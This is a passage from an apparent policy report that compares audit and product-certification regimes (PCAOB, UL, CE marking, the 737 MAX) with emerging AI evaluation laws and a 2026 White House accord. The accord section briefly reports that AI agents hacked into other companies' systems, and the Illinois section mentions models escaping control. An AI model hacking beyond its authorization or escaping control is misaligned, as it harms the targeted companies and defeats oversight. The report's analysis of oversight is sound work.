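Foreign auditors provide a more natural comparison, because some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the board could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. Those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that block foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but the two groups of auditors had looked alike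 before inspections began, so inspection is the likelier explanation. Inspections may have wider benefits too. According to *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, they led non-US companies to raise extra outside capital worth 1.4 per cent of their assets and to increase investment by 0.5 per cent of assets.

Inspections seem to influence auditors largely through publicity and punishment. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* reports a survey of 170 inspectors in 20 countries, who thought that auditors responded mainly to avoid public criticism and enforcement. Inspectors have an interest in believing that, but a cross-country study described by the University of Amsterdam also found some evidence that disclosure and enforcement matter. Pressure from customers apparently matters less, since DeFond and Lennox cite earlier work in which US auditors lost no significant market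 share after bad inspection reports.

Auditors can also make the audits they expect to be inspected look better than their usual work. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams could often predict which of their audits their own firm would inspect, worked harder on those, and went back to their old level of effort after a good rating. At KPMG, staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised the files beforehand, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC.

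### What the recent deficiency rates measure

The board's latest results look excellent. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at each of the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
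| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Brokerage audits fared worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66 per cent of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

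The CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests that the Big Four's sudden improvement could also be explained by a more lenient regulator. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, which could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The article acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The fall is too large to be due to chance, but the figures don't show whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

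The same statistic has also made audits look worse than they were. In DeFond and Lennox's data, the Big Four's deficiency rate for internal-control work rose from under 4 per cent in 2010 to almost 33 per cent in 2013, mainly because the board had told its inspectors to look harder. The study's other evidence suggests that audits were improving. Inspectors also deliberately choose risky audits, so none of these rates describes the average audit. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit firms, makes a similar point about what the reports can measure.

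### Four firms

The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the total value of the US stock market, and they wrote 85 per cent of the internal-control reports in DeFond and Lennox's sample. There were eight such firms in the 1980s. Mergers cut the number to five, and Andersen's collapse left four.

A multinational needs an auditor with staff in dozens of countries, which few firms can offer. It often has fewer than four to choose from, because one or two may already be selling it kinds of consulting that its auditor isn't allowed to provide. Concentration also makes the firms harder to punish. In 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial, and many observers thought they feared that a trial would leave only three large audit firms.

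AI auditing could become concentrated even sooner. An auditor of frontier developers needs scarce specialists and secure access to unreleased models, and it has only a handful of possible clients. If two or three firms did all the work, a regulator would find it very hard to revoke one firm's registration.

### How far the comparison holds

Accounts are measured in money, so an auditor can add up the errors in a company's books, compare the total with its profit and decide whether they matter. Callboard, the hypothetical system for sorting patients' messages, might miss six emergencies and give forty people needlessly alarming advice. There is no natural way to add those failures together, and no body has settled how many of either would be too many. Accounts also cover a fixed period, whereas Callboard can change halfway through an audit.

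AI evaluation has no easy substitute for accounting's long record of errors. When a company corrects its old accounts, the public learns that an earlier audit missed something. DeFond and Lennox used those corrections to test whether adverse opinions had gone to the right companies. Without a comparable record of AI evaluations that later proved wrong, researchers would struggle to run the same test on AI evaluators.

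These differences are smaller than they look. Many figures in a set of accounts are estimates, such as the future losses on a bank's loans, and failures to test estimates properly were among the most common deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton. Accounting also lacked many of its present standards and methods when audits became compulsory. The independent accounting standards board came 40 years after the 1933 Act, and auditors learned to inspect the inventory in warehouses only after a fraud. Waiting for mature standards before requiring AI evaluations would therefore hold them to a stricter test than Congress applied to accounting. But AI evaluators have no equivalent of double-entry bookkeeping, which accountants had used for centuries by 1933. It records every transaction twice, so many errors show up as totals that don't match.

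The audit of internal controls transfers best to AI because it examines what a company does. An auditor can establish whether Callboard's maker ran its emergency test before each update without deciding how safe Callboard ought to be. The PCAOB's way of inspecting auditors transfers for a similar reason. An inspector could ask an AI auditor for its test messages, the doctors' agreed answers and the complete results, and judge whether they supported its opinion. The auditor would have to keep those records, and the developer would have to let an inspector see them. Mandatory audits, a levy that clients can't withhold and published findings could also be used outside accounting.

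The annual clean opinion is a poor fit for Callboard. Investors can use one for a year because it covers a period that has ended. A patient's message goes to whatever version of Callboard is running when it arrives, so an opinion on Callboard would have to name the version the auditor tested and lapse when the maker changed it in any way that could affect the result.

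## How product testing and certification were built

Product testers in the US got many of their first customers from insurers, who had to pay when a boiler exploded or a shop burned down, whereas financial auditors got most of theirs from an Act of Congress. State and federal governments later wrote the private tests into law. European governments took a more planned approach from the 1980s, setting broad safety requirements and leaving the details to standards bodies and private certifiers.

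### Boiler insurance

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to HSB, an insurer founded in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Many factory owners regarded explosions as acts of God. HSB's founders thought that regular inspection would prevent them, and that owners would accept an inspector who came with an insurance policy. The policy also gave the company a reason to inspect properly, because it had to pay if its inspector missed a cracked plate. By 1869 it had 2,500 boilers under its care. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that when one in Providence was slightly damaged, the company sent an inspector at once and paid for the repair.

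Boiler insurance was mostly an engineering business. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916, Fitch reports that inspection used up about half of all premiums. In HSB's early years, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year, so at that ratio about $20 went on inspection. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Nobody knows how many of those defects would have led to explosions, but Fitch reports that insurers' losses fell where they inspected and warns that spending less on inspection would raise losses again.

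Most railway locomotives ran uninsured, and they had a terrible record of explosions. Fitch saw signs that these explosions were becoming rarer after a federal agency began requiring its approval for locomotive design and inspection. Disasters also led states to regulate boilers. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state passed a boiler law two years later. Mechanical engineers then wrote a national boiler code, which most states adopted. Many states let an insurer's qualified inspector carry out the inspection the law requires, so private inspectors kept their jobs and gained legal authority.

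### Underwriters Laboratories

Electricity gave fire insurers a similar problem in the 1890s. William Merrill, a young engineer who had worked on the wiring of the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, set up a one-room laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*. Two insurers' associations, the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association, supported the laboratory (*Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*), which became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Equipment manufacturers also paid for some of the early experiments, according to *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, a Scientific American article sponsored by UL.

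Joint funding made sense. An insurer that paid for wiring tests by itself would have cut its rivals' losses as well as its own.

UL soon found that testing a sample was not enough, because a manufacturer could submit a good switch and then sell bad ones. It began sending inspectors to factories to compare the output with the approved sample, and put labels only on goods that matched. In a 1914 speech reprinted by Schulte (2012) in *Fire Protection History*, Merrill described inspectors at about 1,000 factories and 40 million labels a year, up from a few thousand nine years earlier. By then 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. In some industries it also collected products after months or years of use, tested them again and kept a monthly score of their faults.

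Manufacturers that wanted approval paid for this service, which moved most of the cost away from the insurers. This is the client-pays model, as in auditing, but with the useful difference that the insurers who relied on the label had helped create the laboratory and lost money if it approved a switch that started fires.

### How a private mark became nearly compulsory

Most manufacturers have little choice but to put a UL mark on a household toaster, although no general federal law requires one. Insurers and electrical trades wrote a National Electrical Code in 1897, and cities and states turned later editions into law. The code requires approved equipment in many places. Local building inspectors can't test a circuit breaker in a cellar, so they look for a recognised laboratory's label. Large retailers often demand a label too, partly to avoid defending a lawsuit over an untested appliance.

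The workplace rules went further and favoured two laboratories. In the early 1970s the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required electrical equipment to be approved by a nationally recognised laboratory "such as" UL or Factory Mutual, an insurers' laboratory, but it had no working procedure for recognising any others. MET, a small Baltimore laboratory, applied in 1974 and waited about 15 years. MET sued in 1982, and in 1984 OSHA conceded that it had created a duopoly. MET sued again in 1987, when an irritated judge gave the agency 120 days to finish its rule. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) tells the story from MET's side, but court orders and OSHA's own admissions support much of it.

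OSHA's rule, published in the Federal Register (1988), removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and set up a programme for recognising testing laboratories. To qualify, a laboratory must be able to test the relevant equipment, have controls to ensure that products match the standard, be independent of manufacturers and suppliers, and have procedures for producing reliable reports and handling complaints. OSHA reviews each applicant and invites public comment. UL and Factory Mutual got five years of temporary recognition, while newcomers went through the full review.

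UL still had at least 80 per cent of the market for certifying appliances in 1995. Even so, an article in Compliance Engineering reported lower costs and much shorter waits once manufacturers could ask several laboratories for quotes. The article gives no figures for either and does not address whether the products got safer.

UL had meanwhile started programmes that let manufacturers run some of the tests themselves. OSHA's lead auditor wrote in an internal memo that these programmes appeared to go beyond what the agency's rules allowed. But billions of dollars of commerce depended on the programmes, and nobody had shown that they endangered anyone. In March 1995 OSHA resolved the conflict by issuing a looser interpretation of its rules. OSHA's dependence on UL put it in much the same position as prosecutors dealing with the Big Four audit firms.

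### The European system

European governments once tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each product, which was too slow. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach. The law now states only *essential requirements*, such as that an electrical appliance must not reach dangerous temperatures, and leaves out details such as how hot the side of a toaster may get.

*Harmonised standards* supply those details. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write each standard, and committees made up largely of industry experts draft it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer can follow it to show that a product meets the essential requirements, as the UK government explains in *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025). Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer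 may use another method but must then prove that it is good enough.

For low-risk products, the manufacturer tests the product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark without any outside check, though many shoppers wrongly think the mark shows independent approval. For riskier products, the law requires a *notified body*, a certifier that a national government has assessed and reported to the European Commission. For example, a manufacturer can sell a very small boiler on the basis of its own declaration, but above fairly low limits of pressure and volume, a notified body has to examine the design, the production or both.

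A manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body and can use one in another member state, so a lenient body may attract business. A notified body can also follow its procedures and still miss a fraud, as happened with the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

*Market surveillance*, the government's check on products already on sale, is thin. *European product act* (Ashton 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 two years earlier, because the number of parcels had grown so fast. When authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces in 2025, 55 per cent broke the rules, and laboratory tests found 84 per cent dangerous. The authorities had deliberately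 targeted risky goods, so the average product is surely better, but the results are bad enough to show that a CE mark means little if the seller expects no checks.

Enforcement also varies between countries. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German certifiers, wants an EU agency to make it more consistent. Its members would probably gain from stricter enforcement, but uneven enforcement is a common complaint.

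Standards also take years to produce. *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), in which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC defend their work, gives an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request to official publication. Drafting took 3.1 years for standards written from scratch in Europe, and the rest of the time went on steps such as the Commission's requests and assessments. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut the average from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). One change would let manufacturers rely on interim documents while a full standard is being prepared.

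### One toaster, two routes

Fathom cites the UL mark on a toaster as an example of the kind of signal that AI systems lack. The same toaster would go through different processes to reach shops in the US and the EU.

| Step | In the US | Who pays | In the EU | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to check | Retailers and fear of lawsuits | – | The law requires a safe product and a CE mark | – |
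| Standard | UL or another standards body writes it | The body, plus employers of the experts | European committees write it | Employers of the experts, with some EU money |
| Test | A recognised laboratory tests a sample | Manufacturer | The manufacturer tests it or hires a laboratory | Manufacturer |
| Decision | The laboratory certifies the toaster | Manufacturer | The manufacturer signs a declaration | Manufacturer |
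| Later checks | The laboratory's inspectors visit the factory | Manufacturer | Government inspectors check a few products on sale | Taxpayers |
| Dangerous fault | The laboratory withdraws its mark, and a federal agency can seek a recall | Mainly the manufacturer | National authorities can order a recall | Mainly the manufacturer |

Outside organizations check the American toaster more than the European one, even though European law sets more detailed requirements. OSHA's workplace rules also apply if an employer puts the American toaster in an office kitchen. Shoppers in both markets pay for most of the checks through the toaster's price.

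Close regulation does not guarantee a large evaluation industry. Europe regulates toasters closely, but this creates very little work for independent evaluators because the manufacturer's own declaration satisfies the law. Europe's boiler rules create far more work for them.

### How one test counts in many countries

If the toaster's manufacturer wants to sell in 30 countries, paying for 30 sets of tests would be wasteful. But a regulator in Brazil has no obvious reason to trust a laboratory in Poland.

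The usual way to check that laboratories and certifiers are competent is an accreditation hierarchy based on the ISO/IEC 17000 family of standards. A laboratory that tests a product such as a toaster follows ISO/IEC 17025, which covers such things as trained staff, calibrated thermometers and valid methods. If a separate body certifies the product, it follows ISO/IEC 17065. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, assesses the laboratory and the certifier for that particular kind of work. The accreditation body itself follows ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditors from other countries visit to check that it does. Accreditation bodies that pass sign agreements to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent.

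The laboratory pays its accreditor and recovers the money through its test fees. Each EU country normally has a single national accreditation body, while the US has several competing accreditors. The European Commission's handbook, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, says the EU's national bodies must not compete or act commercially, since an accreditor that needed customers would have a reason to be lenient.

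The IECEE runs an international scheme for electrical goods in which certifiers in more than 50 countries accept one another's test reports. A toaster manufacturer takes the same report to each national certifier and pays for extra tests only where local rules differ, for example on plugs and voltage.

Governments can go further and sign *mutual recognition agreements*, under which one country accepts the other's certifiers for its own legal requirements. These are harder to make work, because even countries that share a standard may not trust each other's certifiers. The EU and the US signed one in 1998, but its section on electrical safety was never put into practice because OSHA wanted to assess European laboratories itself.

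### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft go through some of the strictest certification of any product. Two 737 MAX airliners nevertheless crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had for years let selected Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the roughly 1,500 who worked in this programme. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year.

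Boeing first designed MCAS to make small adjustments in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but some of the FAA staff who needed to know never got a full account of the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

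The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 was harsher. It found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the delegated employees who replied reported undue pressure. It also found that the aircraft had complied with the FAA's rules, which was perhaps the most uncomfortable finding for certifiers.

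Some inquiries blamed delegation, but an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the US should improve it, not scrap it. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. That was a good reason to use them, but it also meant the agency couldn't easily tell when they had left something out.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event, and the FAA required new pilot training before the aircraft flew again. In December 2020 Congress changed the certification system. The FAA must now approve the delegated employees individually, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on certain critical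 features.

These changes kept the delegates on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the new law found that Boeing's reorganisation of the programme had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. AI developers' staff likewise know more than regulators do, and a regulator that relied on them to do checks would need enough experts of its own to notice what was missing.

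### Weekly updates, open-ended uses and missing loss data

AI evaluators can worry less than UL did about differences between copies of a product. UL sent inspectors to 1,000 factories because the millionth switch might be worse than the first. Every copy of a program like Callboard can be identical to the one in the laboratory, and a simple software check can confirm that it is. The same message may still get different answers on different days, so the laboratory has to run each test many times.

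Callboard becomes harder to certify when its maker changes it every week. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) explains that European product law treats an altered product as new if the change affects its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and someone then makes the product available. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* notes that a three-point test also covers software changes. But somebody has to test Callboard's update to learn whether the risk has grown, which is much of the work the rule is meant to save. Callboard's maker could also write a risk assessment broad enough to "foresee" almost any update. And a standard that takes four or six years to write can't contain much detail about this year's models.

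A toaster has few uses, so its standard can cover foreseeable misuses. The model inside Callboard might also draft contracts or advise a farmer on pesticides. Boiler insurers had a mild version of this problem and dealt with it by considering where each boiler was used. Fitch reports that explosions were more common in sawmills than in street-railway power plants, and that boilers used only for heating caused much smaller losses than those supplying power. Evaluators could likewise certify Callboard only for sorting messages in a doctor's surgery. The developer of the underlying model would then have no certificate, and someone else would have to look for dangers that appear across all its uses.

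Thresholds are harder to set. To decide whether Callboard may miss 2 per cent of emergencies or only 0.2 per cent, a standards committee would want to know how often such misses injure people and what the injuries cost, but hardly anyone has collected those figures for AI. Fathom makes the related point that insurers have little basis for underwriting evaluators' work.

HSB's founders had little loss data either. Fitch writes that they looked at the limited experience of a few English companies and set their first rates, between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, probably mostly by judgement. The company survived, helped by low limits on each policy. It could also correct its rates, because a boiler explosion is hard to miss and usually leaves traces of its cause in the metal. But if Callboard wrongly tells a patient to wait, the patient may die at home without anyone connecting the death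 to the software. Surgeries would therefore have to record what happened to patients after Callboard sorted their messages, and share those records with evaluators, before a committee could base a pass mark on much more than judgement.

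## What makes anyone buy an evaluation

Demand for AI evaluation exists when somebody will pay enough for competent work. A company may pay because the law requires it, because a government agency or another customer won't buy its product otherwise, because investors insist, or because it made a public promise. None of these reasons guarantees a good evaluation. Suppose Callboard's maker can pay £3,000 for an afternoon of trial questions or £60,000 for a full test in which doctors check the answers. The full test makes business sense only if somebody would notice the difference, so if surgeries only ask whether an outsider has tested Callboard, the sensible choice is the cheaper option.

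The boiler insurer HSB noticed when its inspectors did poor work, because it had to pay for the explosions. Few buyers of AI evaluations have such a strong reason to care whether the evaluations are done well.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to make frontier developers buy an outside audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported.

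The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to a "large frontier developer", which it defines as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The Act limits that term to incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. Callboard's maker is far too small to qualify, and six missed emergencies would not meet the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

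A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and public reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test any models. If a developer promises in its framework to test, before each release, whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor has to find out whether the developer ran the test.

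The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may first redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. Skipping the audit or breaking its own framework can cost a developer as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can sue. For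 a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial.

A careless audit could easily go unnoticed under these rules. The attorney general reads a redacted report, the penalties apply to developers, not auditors, and no public body inspects the auditors' work. Outside experts may spot a weak method, because the report must describe the method and name the people who did the audit, but they would find it much harder to check the evidence itself.

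Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the legislature moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The legislature also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns.

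The Act will create prestigious work for auditors, but not much of it. If ten companies qualified and each paid auditors $5 million a year, the total would be $50 million a year.

### Three state laws and the complaint about a patchwork

California and New York regulate the same companies without requiring an audit. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a yearly audit. The law that passed a year later, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure, as does New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Latham & Watkins' comparison shows that the three laws are otherwise similar.

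| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Large developer | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
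| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In California and New York, a developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. That gives it some reason to hire a respected evaluator, since reporting that it used none would look bad. But the developer decides what the evaluator examines and for how long. Akerman, another law firm, notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

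Companies often object that state mandates split the national market. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. OpenAI apparently agrees with the second view. It has endorsed the three-state approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

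For frontier developers, the objection is weak so far. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, and only Illinois requires an audit. The objection would become stronger if New York introduced an audit with different criteria or different rules about who may do it. Illinois has prepared for a federal law but not for a conflicting audit in another state. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a developer can follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois one only if the federal standard includes equivalent audits. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reporting. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, has acknowledged that federal action would be preferable.

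A patchwork of state tests would hurt a company like Callboard's maker much more, because it has no compliance department. Passing 20 different tests for medical software in 20 states might cost it more than it earns. Evaluators would sell more reports, but patients would gain little from the duplicate testing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers far more companies than the state laws do, but it leaves most of the checking to them. For many "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. A notified body has to take part mainly when a provider of biometric identification hasn't fully applied the relevant standards, or when the AI is in a product, such as a medical device, that already needs a notified body under older law.

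Systems that triage emergency patients are on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Callboard's maker would have to assess the product to sell it in the EU. The Act alone would let the maker do this itself, but Callboard would probably also count as a medical device, and medical device law would then require an outside assessment by a notified body.

These high-risk duties have not started. The main group was due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission had argued that companies could hardly comply before the technical standards were ready. That argument is reasonable, but the delay is hard on certifiers that hired staff for 2026, because no customers will be legally required to use them for another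 16 months.

The largest general-purpose models come under separate rules, which the amendment left in force. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also calls for qualified independent evaluators. The code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable in a young market, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement to use them.

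Poor work is more likely to be discovered here than in Illinois, because the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. A developer that relied on a flattering evaluation would risk having the AI Office evaluate the model again. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

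### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried making companies buy evaluations of AI, with poor results. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also notify candidates.

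The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under an old federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But the city set no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

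In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit.

Nobody can tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. The city's rules apply only where a tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have interpreted the rule in its own favour, or might be ignoring it. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" for this reason. A low ratio in a published audit could also help a rejected applicant sue. The fine for not publishing one is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500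 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about such tools went to the wrong place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

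The city had plenty of legal authority, but it had no list of the companies that were required to get an audit and no staff who could tell when one was missing. Most employers could avoid buying an audit, so the quality of the audits hardly mattered to them.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act created customers for audits. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission publishes the list of services it has designated, so a company can't quietly decide that the rule doesn't apply to it. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and most of their first audit reports came out in late 2024. The large accounting firms did much of the auditing.

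The auditors check a long list of duties, from handling complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as threats to elections. Some duties are easy to audit, such as providing a complaints button. Others require "reasonable" steps against a risk that nobody knows how to measure. A negative conclusion on any single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one failing gets the same overall opinion as a platform with 20. In some of the first reports, auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the ones outsiders most wanted to know about.

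The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and later publish the audit report with its response. Researchers and campaigners can then read both, and the Commission can compare them with what its own investigators learn. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, in an investigation it had opened before the first audit reports existed. The fine is some evidence that the Commission is willing to act, but no evidence that audits helped.

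These two laws suggest that a mandate creates demand when the regulator knows who has to buy and can impose a fine larger than the auditor's fee. The Illinois law falls between the two. The state will publish a list of the large developers that file a disclosure statement, and a frontier developer is much harder to overlook than an employer with a CV filter. But the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois is $3 million, whereas 6 per cent of $500 million is $30 million. A platform audit also shows that a company can comply fully with a duty to buy and still leave the audit's readers unsure what they have learned.

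### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far preferred promises to mandates. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

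The companies had good reasons to promise something. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

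The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of protection:

- internal controls, including measures to stop AI systems from hacking or gaining access to other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that monitors the models and deals with the risks it finds
- outside auditors or evaluators, who assess whether the systems work as their designers intended
- an independent committee of the board, which oversees the findings and the company's response

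*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding". Its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A Senate bill that would have made reviews mandatory failed to advance on the same day.

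The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December a government task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed deadlines with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

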